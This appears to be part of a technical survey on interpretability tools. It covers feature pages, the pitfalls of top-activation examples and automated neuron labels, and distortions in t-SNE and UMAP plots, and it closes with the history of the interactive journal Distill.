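### What a feature page contains

Bricken and colleagues published the pages that later tools imitated. One of their features, A/1/3450, responds to Arabic script. Its page has these parts:

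- *Example texts.* The background colour of each token shows how strongly the feature fired there. An underline shows how the model's prediction of that token changes when the software sets the feature to zero, with one colour for tokens the feature had helped to predict and another for tokens it had made less likely. In one Arabic passage, the feature helped with every token in Arabic script and hurt the full stop.
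- *A histogram of activations.* It shows how often the feature fires at each strength.
- *Output tokens.* These are the tokens the feature makes more or less likely to come next. For Arabic script, they are mostly Arabic characters and pieces of them.
- *Weaker examples.* The page also samples texts from several ranges between zero and the feature's maximum.

The output tokens come from the weights and not from any text. Leaving out a normalization step, the effect of feature $i$ on every possible next token is

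$$\ell_i = d_i\, W_{\text{down}}\, W_{\text{unembed}},$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $W_{\text{down}}$ holds the output weights of the MLP layer, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ turns the result into a score for each token. This works well in Bricken and colleagues' model because it has only one layer, so nothing comes after the MLP. In a deeper model, later layers can change the effect.

Other groups can make such pages with sae_vis, an open Python library. McDougall (2024), in *SAE Visualizer*, describes one view that shows everything about a single feature, like Anthropic's pages, and another that ranks the features that matter most on a text the user supplies. Under the announcement post, *SAE-VIS*, commenters from Google DeepMind's interpretability team and Neuronpedia wrote that they were already using the library. McDougall no longer actively maintains it, but SAELens, a larger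 toolkit for sparse autoencoders, uses its own version of the code.

### Twenty examples out of a million

Suppose a feature is active on a million tokens in a dataset and its page shows the 20 strongest, or 0.002 percent of them. Even with a sample this small, if the 20 were chosen at random and all fitted the label, the label would very probably fit at least about 86 percent of the million. But 20 examples chosen for their strength are almost no evidence about the rest.

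Suppose that 50,000 of the million tokens are in texts about chess, with an average activation of 8, and that the other 950,000 have nothing in common and an average activation of 0.5. All the top examples will be about chess, but the label "chess" would be right for only 5 percent of the tokens. If we weight the tokens by activation, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curve detectors, the label would cover 400,000 of the total activation of 875,000, or 46 percent.

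The Arabic feature is a real but milder case. Bricken and colleagues wrote a program that estimates from the characters whether a text is in Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. The Arabic share is 98 percent where the activation is above 5 and only 25 percent where the feature is barely active. Some mismatches may come from errors in the program. For a similar feature that fires on DNA sequences, most apparent errors were DNA that the program had missed because of a space or a punctuation mark.

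Top examples can also leave out something a unit does. Bricken and colleagues looked for Arabic script in the top 20 examples of each of the model's 512 neurons and found it in only one example. The neuron whose activity best matched that of the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Someone reading the neurons' top examples would have had little reason to think that the model treats Arabic separately.

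Vision researchers face the same problem, as the experiments with slightly milder test photographs showed.

### One neuron, three meanings

The choice of dataset matters as well. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, took neurons from the last layer of BERT and looked up the ten sentences that activated each one most in four collections of text. For neuron 221, three of the collections gave these results:

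| Collection | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket or a case |

Anyone who had used only one collection of sentences would have found a clear meaning. Pairs of annotators who didn't know how the software had chosen the sentences agreed that there was a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, compared with 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. But the patterns changed between collections, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. The annotators also found patterns in 82 percent of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. So a neat pattern among the top ten sentences isn't evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

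Bolukbasi and colleagues think much of this comes from how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar vectors, and each collection occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours. The ten northernmost towns in France probably share a regional cuisine, and so do the ten northernmost in Italy, but "north" doesn't mean either cuisine. Consistent with this, the top sentences were closer to being nearest neighbours for directions with a pattern than for directions without one. Bolukbasi and colleagues also attribute part of the effect to the annotators, some of whom found patterns much more readily than others.

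Some meanings did hold up across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each of four collections into five groups by a neuron's activation, then checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from the weakest group to the strongest. This happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-token pairs in any one collection, but for only 1.9 percent in all four. That 1.9 percent is still far above chance, since random orderings would pass the test only 1.7 percent of the time even in one collection.

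The study covered 25 neurons and used one vector per sentence, so it doesn't tell us how often the same thing happens with sparse autoencoder features. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies are less vulnerable to this problem because each one promotes a specific next token. Its prompts come from the Pile, a mixture of many datasets, and each neuron's top prompts come from at least two of those datasets. Two datasets are better than one, but Bolukbasi and colleagues would have found two different meanings for neuron 221 with almost any two of the datasets they used.

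A dataset can also make a unit look less meaningful than it is. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) presented Neuronpedia pages for a small model that OpenAI had trained only on Python code. Ordinary Python files contain comments and names that this model had never seen, and the top examples made little sense. After Lin and colleagues removed or replaced the unfamiliar strings, the pages became easier to interpret. This is reasonable because the simplified code is closer to the model's training data, but a researcher who keeps changing the dataset until the pages look clear will sometimes end up with an illusion like neuron 221.

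### Colours and short excerpts

The way a page colours tokens can make weak examples look strong. Suppose a feature's highest activation anywhere is 10, and the page shows these two texts:

| Text | Most active token | Activation | Shade if scaled to this text | Shade if scaled to the feature's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The knight took the bishop" | bishop | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| "A quiet night in town" | night | 0.5 | 100% | 5% |

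If the page gives the strongest token in each text the darkest colour, the two examples look equally strong, although one activation is twenty times the other. This undoes much of the benefit of showing weaker examples, because the reader can't see that they are weak. Scaling the colours to the feature's maximum fixes this but makes the highlight in the second text nearly invisible. A page can avoid both problems by scaling the colours this way and printing the highest activation beside each text.

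Short excerpts can make different features look the same. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical writing. If a page showed only a few tokens around each "the", a reader would label many of these features "the word 'the'". Excerpts can also be too short to check a label against. A nine-token excerpt about a knight drawing his sword could come from a fantasy game or a history book.

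### Scoring the labels

In a 2023 OpenAI project, GPT-4 labelled every neuron in a GPT-2 model. GPT-4 then guessed each neuron's activations from its label alone, and the label's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Chiaburu and colleagues later did much the same for images.

Few of the explanations scored well, and scores were lower for neurons in larger models. OpenAI raised the scores by asking GPT-4 for counterexamples and having it revise its explanation, or by using a more capable model to write the explanation. Even GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people.

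In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined whether the few explanations with high scores are reliable, testing 300 of the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation, put each one in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired on it. They also searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether those fit the explanation.

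The neurons fired on 64 percent of the strings that fit their explanations, and only 50 percent of the strings that activated them fit. One neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, for colour words, fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". Explanations paired with random neurons did far worse, so the explanations do contain information. But among these neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 didn't mean a more accurate explanation (the correlation was −0.1).

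The choice of examples can also hide errors in a neuron's label. OpenAI scored each label on ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". This error affects the score only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of that is about 0.5 percent, so the wrong label will almost always get a perfect score.

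Some labels are also too vague to be right or wrong. For example, it is unclear whether "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30 percent of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", which doesn't specify how close the relation is.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labelled neurons influence how the model uses the concept in their label. For a neuron labelled "years", they would run the model on "The year after 2000 is", save the neuron's activation, and insert it while running the model on "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now answer 2001. They swapped whole groups of neurons, on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. Neurons with the best-scoring labels changed the answers no more often than random neurons did, except on numbers. Neurons chosen directly for firing on the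 right words in the test sentences did much better. Access to the test sentences gave this second method a somewhat unfair advantage, but the result shows that useful neurons existed and the labels did not identify them. They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

### Features of an untrained network

Even an accurate label may describe something the network never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They also trained autoencoders on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. These copies have learned nothing and can't predict text.

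A Llama model labeled 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. The labels were then scored with a method called fuzzing, which highlights tokens in several texts. The feature fired on the highlighted tokens in some texts but not in others, and the Llama model has to use the label to tell which are which. The score is the probability that it ranks a correct highlight above an incorrect one, so 0.5 means guessing.

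The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. The result for the smallest model fits an earlier control by Bricken and colleagues, who found a clear gap for their one-layer model. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the score was near 0.5.

This last control suggests where the readable features come from. In the other random networks, the word "span" always enters as the same vector, and the random layers' output for it is still recognizable, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that fires on "span". The label "the word 'span'" will be correct and score very well, although the network has done nothing interesting with the word. Bricken and colleagues found many such single-token features when they shuffled their model's weights. The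 rest fired on odd subsets of LaTeX or code that they couldn't explain.

Heap and colleagues therefore measured how many different tokens a feature responds to. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that fires only on "span" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, entropy was lower and didn't rise. So the autoencoders did find something different in the trained models, but the difference didn't show up in the usual score. High entropy doesn't imply abstractness, though, since a feature that fires equally on eight unrelated words also has an entropy of 3, and the control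 with inconsistent vectors had high entropy throughout.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that nearly all interpretability methods are prone to false findings. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper reproduces this mistake by searching an untrained copy of BERT for activations that correlate with whether a film review is positive. With a 5 percent threshold, 300 such tests will produce about 15 hits by chance. Browsing a catalogue for a feature that matches a concept carries the same risk, as does clicking through linked views.

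Correcting for the number of tests would remove these hits, but not the "span" feature, which fires on "span" far more reliably than chance would allow. The paper therefore recommends comparing a finding with what the same method finds in randomized networks. By luck alone, the trained network would beat 20 randomized ones with a probability of 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. This comparison takes little compute for many methods, but a sparse autoencoder would presumably have to be trained anew for each randomized network. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, so its recommendation doesn't rule out browsing feature pages for that purpose.

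According to the paper, a harder problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the evidence equally well. For example, "the year 2000" and "years 2000 and 2001" both fit ten examples that don't mention 2001. More examples of the same kind won't distinguish them, so the paper advises researchers to report every explanation that still fits or find a test that separates them.

### What helps

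*Sampling by strength.* To compare features with neurons, Bricken and colleagues divided each one's activations into 11 equal ranges and sampled from all of them, much as HeadVis later did for attention heads. One of the researchers scored 412 ranges from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features. He considered a score above 8 quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant he couldn't guess what the feature or neuron represented. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. This is good evidence that the features are clearer than the neurons, although it relies on one person's judgement. The stronger ranges fitted their labels better than the weaker ones.

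Sampling from equal activation ranges doesn't show how a feature usually behaves. In the chess example, most of the million activations would be in the lowest range, which gets only one eleventh of the samples. A page needs both a random sample of active tokens, to show what the feature usually fires on, and samples from equal ranges, to show whether its meaning changes with strength.

*Negative examples.* Activating texts can't show where a feature fails to fire. The Arabic feature, for example, missed the prefix "al-" five times in a set of random examples, and a different feature fired in those same places. Random texts make poor negative examples because nearly all of them are irrelevant, as the "2001" case showed. The best ones fit the feature's label and are likely to reveal an error in it, like the phrases GPT-3.5 wrote for Huang and colleagues.

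An ordinary page shows only a unit's strongest positive activations, but some units' negative activations also carry meaning. This is true in OpenAI's Python model, so Lin and colleagues show both ends. One neuron's strongest positive activations are on the keyword `for`, and its strongest negative ones are on the function `sorted`.

An autoencoder is trained only on a model's activations, not on how they affect its output. If a feature that fires on Arabic also makes the model write Arabic, that effect is independent evidence for the label. Bricken and colleagues prompted their model with the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the Arabic feature at its maximum, and the resulting text matched the label. They also asked Claude to predict from each label which tokens the feature or neuron promotes, with half of the candidates chosen at random. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features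 and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so even feature labels often failed to predict the output.

Language models still write most labels, and the prompt matters a lot. When Lin and colleagues used an existing labelling program on the Python model, it described units as "snippets of code", which is true of everything that model reads. The new program they wrote for Python produced labels like "for loop and its iterable". These more specific labels are more useful because they are easier to prove wrong, but Lin and colleagues warn that they haven't fully validated this work.

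Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim set a stricter standard for the same model on the site Weightpedia. They change one weight at a time to zero, measure how much the model's predictions change on many texts, and look at examples from several levels of effect. They want to write a short program that correctly predicts when the weight matters. A program has to be more precise than a description like "related to", and anyone can run it on new text and count the errors.

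## What do t-SNE and UMAP plots preserve, and what do they distort?

A feature page covers one feature at a time. To see how thousands of features or activation vectors relate, researchers usually draw a projection plot, which gives each vector a position on a flat map. Activation atlases, AttentionViz and ConceptViz all contain such maps. Readers are only sometimes right to interpret nearby points as similar, islands as categories and wide gaps as large differences.

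### Why two dimensions lose distances

Three points on a sheet of paper can all be the same distance apart, but a fourth point at that distance from the other three has to sit off the paper. In general, $n$ equidistant points need $n-1$ dimensions. The best flat drawing of four such points is a square, whose diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides. In a flat drawing of 10,000 points, the furthest pair will be at least about a hundred times as far apart as the closest pair, because points kept a minimum distance apart have to spread over a large area.

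Vectors inside a neural network are often nearly equidistant from each other. Most pairs of features in a large dictionary are nearly at right angles, and two vectors of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart. A two-dimensional plot can't keep that many points equally far apart, so much of its large-scale layout is an artifact.

In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) say that keeping every distance among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20 percent would take at least 1,842 dimensions. That number equals the standard formula $8 \ln n / \varepsilon^2$ with $n = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which gives enough dimensions for any dataset of $n$ points. Many real datasets would need fewer, though hardly any would need only two.

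Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most and plots each point's position along the first two. It can't make two points look further apart than they are, so a gap in a PCA plot is real. But points that overlap may be far apart in the dimensions the plot leaves out. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) maps 485,900 paragraphs of Simple English Wikipedia, each turned by a language model into a vector of 768 numbers. The first two components accounted for 6.6 percent of the variance, and the PCA plot was a blur. t-SNE and UMAP maps of the same vectors showed many separate clusters with clear topics, such as mathematics and video games.

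### How t-SNE and UMAP arrange the points

t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, gives up on most distances and concentrates on which points are neighbours:

1. For each point $x_i$, convert its distances to the other points into probabilities that add up to 1, with closer points getting more:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

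2. Choose each width $\sigma_i$ so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity. It equals $2^{H_i}$, where $H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$.
3. Average the two directions, so that $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$ for $n$ points.
4. Give each point a position $y_i$ on the map and compute similarities there with a different curve:

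$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

5. Move the points in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the two sets of similarities:

$$\sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

If a point's three neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3, t-SNE with $\sigma = 1$ gives them probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, for a perplexity of 1.7. With $\sigma = 2$, the probabilities are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, and the perplexity is 2.8. If all three distances were ten times as large, t-SNE would use a $\sigma$ ten times as large to reach the same perplexity, and the probabilities would not change. The map therefore does not show how spread out a neighbourhood was.

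The curve in step 4 has a heavier tail than the bell curve in step 1. It falls to a hundredth of its peak at a distance of about 10, compared with about 3 for a bell curve of width 1. Moderately similar points can therefore end up well apart, which leaves room for close neighbours but also widens the gaps between clusters. The divergence penalizes separating neighbours far more than misplacing distant points. A close pair with $p = 0.1$ that ends up too far apart, with $q = 0.01$, adds 0.23 to the total. A distant pair that ends up too close, with the two values swapped, adds −0.02.

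UMAP links each point to a chosen number of nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight. Linked points then attract each other, while other pairs, sampled at random, repel. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP's clusters are more compact than t-SNE's because its attraction is stronger. *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, derives the design from topology. But Damrich and Hamprecht worked out the function that the software actually minimizes, and found that the layout reproduces only which points are linked, not the graded weights that the theory prescribes.

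### Size, distance, clumps and rings

Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson demonstrated the common misreadings of t-SNE plots in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016) by running t-SNE on artificial data whose structure they knew.

| Data | What the t-SNE plot shows | The tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, one 10 times as spread out as the other | Two clusters of about the same size | Both groups are equally varied |
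| Three clusters of 50 points, with one pair 5 times as far apart as another | Equal spacing at perplexities below 50 | All three groups are equally different |
| 500 random points in 100 dimensions | Distinct clumps at perplexity 2 | The data contain groups |
| A tight group inside another that is 50 times as spread out | A ring around the tight group at perplexity 50 | The outer points form a loop |

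Clusters come out equal in size because step 2 stretches dense regions and shrinks sparse ones. Distances between clusters are distorted at low perplexity because the probabilities between clusters are practically zero, so how far apart the clusters end up has little effect on step 5. With 50 points per cluster, the plot did show the right spacing at perplexity 50, but with 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities tested did.

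Clumps appear in noise because every random point has some nearest neighbours by chance, and at perplexity 2 the layout depends on almost nothing else. At perplexity 30, the same noise spread out evenly, which is accurate because random points in 100 dimensions lie close to the surface of a sphere. The ring should worry interpretability researchers most, because they look for loops and curves in activations, such as the curve Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters.

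Plots can also miss groups that exist. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which t-SNE didn't faithfully represent real, well-clustered datasets, even with reasonable tuning. A plot without separate clusters is therefore weak evidence that the data has no groups.

### Perplexity and starting positions

The original t-SNE paper suggested perplexities between 5 and 50. In the simplest test, which used two well-separated clusters, every perplexity in that range showed both clusters, though their shapes varied. A perplexity of 100 merged them, because the perplexity has to be smaller than the number of points. Stopping after too few steps squeezed the clusters into lines or even single points.

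Perplexity also affects whether two runs agree. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points that trace a knot. At perplexity 2, two runs gave a circle and the other three broke the loop in different ways. At perplexity 50, all five runs gave the same picture, apart from rotations and reflections.

Runs differ because the search stops at a local optimum, an arrangement where no small movement of the points reduces the mismatch, and which one it reaches depends on where the points started. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Kobak and Linderman showing that the starting positions strongly affect how faithful either kind of map is, and recommending a PCA plot as the start. *Understanding UMAP* (Coenen and Pearce) lists better preservation of global structure among UMAP's advantages over t-SNE. A comparison can't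 support that claim if it starts one method from an informed layout and the other from random positions, because it partly measures the effect of the start.

### Maps of activations and features

Google's Embedding Projector, released in 2016, lets people draw these maps in a web browser. Users load a table of labelled vectors and can switch between PCA, t-SNE and axes they choose. Clicking a point lists its nearest neighbours in the original space, so users can check whether the points beside it on screen are among them.

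For a language model, each point is typically a layer's vector for one token or passage, and the colours show a label such as the topic. The colours can mislead when the labels come from the plot itself. In de Bodt and colleagues' Wikipedia map, the colours mark clusters that a program found in the UMAP picture and a language model then named. The colours would therefore match the islands whatever the data looked like, though a reader who missed the caption might take the match as confirmation. De Bodt and colleagues explain where the clusters came from and warn against using them for further analysis.

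When each point is a feature from a dictionary, the plot depends on the chosen measure of similarity. Features can be compared by their directions, the texts they fire on, or the wording of their explanations, as in ConceptViz. These measures can disagree. For example, a map of directions would scatter the features that the multiple-choice head in HeadVis treats as almost the same.

### The dispute over maps of cells

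The most thorough tests of these plots come from biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells. Chari and Pachter compared t-SNE and UMAP maps of such data with the original measurements. On average, fewer than about 14 of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data were still among its 30 nearest in the map. In groups of cells that were originally all about equally far apart, the ratio of the longest distance to the shortest grew by a factor of between 4 and 200.

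Biologists often merge two datasets and look at a UMAP plot to check that the cells have mixed. Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells with two programs, MNN and Scanorama. In the plots, MNN seemed to have mixed the cells well and Scanorama seemed to have left them apart. But judging by each cell's nearest neighbours in the original space, the two programs had mixed the cells about equally.

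They also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. On two measures of how well a map preserves distances between and within cell types, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive even for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but objected that both measures test only distances, which nobody should expect these methods to preserve. They added measures of neighbourhoods:

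| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and two-dimensional PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours on the map that share the cell's type | over 90% | under 62% |
| A cell's 10 nearest neighbours that stay nearest on the map | 15–40% | under 5% |

t-SNE and UMAP usually replace a cell's exact neighbours with other cells of the same type. The islands for cell types are therefore a pattern that the original data confirmed, since neighbours in the original space also tended to share a type. The labels came from clustering the same data, which could have made this agreement too easy. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated cells whose types they knew, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types. Chari and Pachter had found that a cell's label was harder to predict from a flat map than from a version with more dimensions, but they used 50 neighbours instead of 10 and mostly other datasets.

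Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should compute further results from the two-dimensional coordinates. They disagree about using the maps to explore data. Chari and Pachter argue that an explorer can't tell which patterns are distortions, and so has to study the method and the data at the same time. Lause and colleagues reply that a map is useful for suggesting hypotheses if someone tests them in the original data. Their position seems right for neural networks as long as people actually run the tests, since a researcher usually has all the vectors and can test an idea in minutes.

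### How often published papers misuse the plots

Jeon and colleagues searched for papers on visual analytics systems that project data to two dimensions, found 312, and kept 136 after screening. t-SNE appeared in 75 of those and UMAP in 31. Jeon and colleagues also identified seven tasks that people use the projections for. According to earlier benchmarks and user studies, t-SNE and UMAP suit finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. PCA and MDS, another distance-preserving method, suit comparing distances between points, distances between clusters, the density of clusters, and how clearly known classes separate.

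Papers often used t-SNE and UMAP for all seven tasks, and 44 percent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Around half of the uses of PCA and MDS were also misuses, meaning that the method didn't match the task. Jeon and colleagues didn't check whether any paper's conclusion was false, and some probably hold anyway.

Jeon and colleagues' interviews suggest why the habit persists. Of 12 researchers who regularly use such plots, eight had tuned the settings by hand to get a clear or attractive picture, and four of them didn't understand what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they feared reviewers would criticize anything else. Other fields may differ. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) covers biology, chemistry, physics and business. It found that PCA was much more common than t-SNE or UMAP, but that people also used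 the plots to confirm hypotheses.

### Checks a reader can run

A pattern that appears in only one version of a t-SNE map is suspect, so it helps to redraw the map at several perplexities and from several starting positions. Each run should continue until the points stop moving. A PCA plot should show the share of variance on each axis, and it helps to look at the third and fourth components as well.

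To make a shuffled control, you put the vectors in a table with one row per point, shuffle each column separately, and redraw the map with the same settings. Shuffling keeps each dimension's values but removes all relations between dimensions. If the shuffled map has similar clumps, the clumps in the real map are not evidence of groups. This control would have revealed that the clumps in random noise at perplexity 2 were artifacts. The test is lenient because ordinary correlations between dimensions can also make the real map look different from the shuffled one. Random points drawn with the same correlations as the data are a stricter control.

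A claim based on a map can be tested in the original space. Suppose a map of 1,000 activation vectors has an island of 200 points. If those points were chosen arbitrarily, about 20 percent of their nearest neighbours in the original space would also be in the island. A share of 90 percent would be good evidence of a real group. But 35 percent might be no evidence at all, because t-SNE builds islands out of neighbours, so the share will be above 20 percent even in pure noise. It is fairer to compare the share with that of an island from the shuffled map. If the claim is that two groups are far apart, the relevant measure is the distance between them in the original space, relative to the spread within each.

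Some software automates part of this work. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (2024) describes a way to flag untrustworthy maps and choose better settings. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) presents a package that shows where a map stretches or squeezes the data.

Luger and colleagues coloured the PCA plots for their line-width head using fixed rules about tokens. One rule picked out pairs in which a three-digit number attends to a "1" directly before it. The PCA did not use these rules, so the match between colours and clusters is evidence that the head's vectors differ between its behaviours. Even so, they call PCA "a hypothesis-generation tool rather than a test". Showing that the head uses those differences would take an intervention, as it did for the character-counting curve.

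## Did interactive articles and teaching tools improve understanding?

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* appeared in Distill, an online machine-learning journal with interactive diagrams. Readers of the article can change the perplexity and watch the map form. Distill also published *Feature Visualization*, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and articles on activation atlases and curve detectors. Its founders made the testable claim that such articles would help people understand research.

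### Research debt

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) sets out the reasoning behind the journal Distill, which formally launched that year. It compares learning a field to climbing a mountain. Each generation of researchers adds stones to the top, but hardly anyone builds paths for those who follow. Olah and Carter use "research debt" to mean the missing work of explaining ideas and thinking them through properly.

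Their argument is partly arithmetic. Suppose that $N$ researchers all want to follow each other's work, and that each spends $a$ hours writing an explanation and $b$ hours understanding each explanation by someone else. Each person's total is

$$a + b(N-1).$$

Suppose each person in a group of 50 writes one explanation and reads the other 49. If writing takes 20 hours and reading takes 10, each person spends 510 hours. If 40 more hours of writing would cut the reading time to 6 hours, the total falls to 354. In a group of five, the same change would raise it from 60 hours to 84. Careful explanation saves time only with enough readers, and nearly all the benefit goes to people other than the writer. Olah and Carter thought that many researchers would like to do this work but had no career path for it, because institutions didn't count it as a real contribution.

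The argument depends on how much a better explanation reduces $b$, and the essay gives no measurements of that.

### A figure that recomputes

According to Distill (2018), Gabriel Goh's article *Why Momentum Really Works* was one of the best examples of what the journal wanted. Momentum is a common technique for training networks. Ordinary gradient descent takes small steps downhill on the error, and momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to each new one.

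In the simplest case, the error is a smooth valley that curves more sharply in some directions than in others. Let $\lambda$ be the curvature in one direction, $\alpha$ the step size, and $e_k$ the distance from the bottom after $k$ steps. Then

$$e_{k+1} = (1 + \beta - \alpha\lambda)\,e_k - \beta\, e_{k-1}.$$

Without momentum, each step multiplies the distance by $1 - \alpha\lambda$. The table shows the size of the long-run factor per step for $\alpha = 0.01$. A smaller factor means faster progress.

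| Curvature | No momentum | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.81$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

With $\beta = 0.81$, every direction in the table improves at the same rate. Sharply curved directions improve more slowly than before, but the slowest direction now takes 63 steps instead of 459 to cover 99 percent of the distance. With $\beta = 0.5$, only directions with a curvature above about 9 improve at the same rate, and the slowest direction still takes about 225 steps.

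A printed figure could show any of these columns, but its author has to choose which. An interactive figure recomputes the values when the reader changes a setting, so a reader can check $\beta = 0.7$ immediately. Distill's editors report that Goh discovered gaps in his understanding by building the interface, including how momentum flattens these rates. This is decent evidence that building such a figure can teach its author something, but little evidence about what readers learned.

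Several Distill articles linked their diagrams to notebooks in which readers could run new experiments. By August 2018, over 6,000 readers, about 3 percent of those who viewed the articles, had opened one.

### Why Distill stopped

Distill kept each article in a public code repository and held peer review in the repository's issue tracker, where anyone could read the exchange between reviewers and authors. Readers also sent corrections after publication. In 2018 the editors counted over a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper across 12 papers, and noted that a high average is easier to reach with so few.

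The journal later experimented with threads, which are series of short articles published one at a time with comments from other researchers. The Circuits thread began in 2020 with *Zoom In* and included the studies of curve detectors and weight banding. This format suited work that took months and changed direction.

On 2 July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus and said it might extend it indefinitely. The editors no longer believed that a journal would win academic credit for unusual formats. In their view, open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones ignored them even in a journal. The editors now thought the main obstacle to producing such articles was the labour and the rare combination of scientific and design skill they required.

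Running a journal also gave Distill's editors conflicting jobs. They sometimes spent 50 hours or more helping to improve a single article, and then had to decide whether to reject it. Because few people made such articles, many came from the editors, and critics saw this as favouritism. The editors therefore held back some of their own articles that they considered valuable. Several volunteers burned out, and reviews became slow.

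### Publishing without a journal

The editors recommended self-publication and left their template free to use. David Ha and his collaborators had already used it for an article on world models, and VISxAI, a workshop on explaining AI with visualizations, accepted similar articles. Anthropic used the format on a larger scale in its Transformer Circuits Thread, a website that opened the same year. It published Elhage and colleagues' framework for transformers there, and later *Towards Monosemanticity*, which has browsable feature pages. Chris Olah, who helped draft Distill's statement, is an author of several articles in the thread. Anthropic was still releasing research with live displays in 2026, when it published HeadVis.

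Self-publication removes the conflict between mentoring and rejecting authors, but someone still has to do the work. A company can pay for it, which gives large laboratories an advantage over academic groups. Coding models probably make the figures easier to draw, as HeadVis assumes, but authors must still decide what a figure should show.

Interactive articles are also harder to preserve than PDFs because they may need scripts, data files and a server that someone else runs. OpenAI Microscope may no longer load, so readers of a Circuits article could lose the neuron pages it links to. Lucid's notebooks depend on an old version of TensorFlow. Saving a page with its scripts and data in a web archive file lets a browser replay it later. This preserves figures that compute everything in the browser, but not those that request results from a live model.

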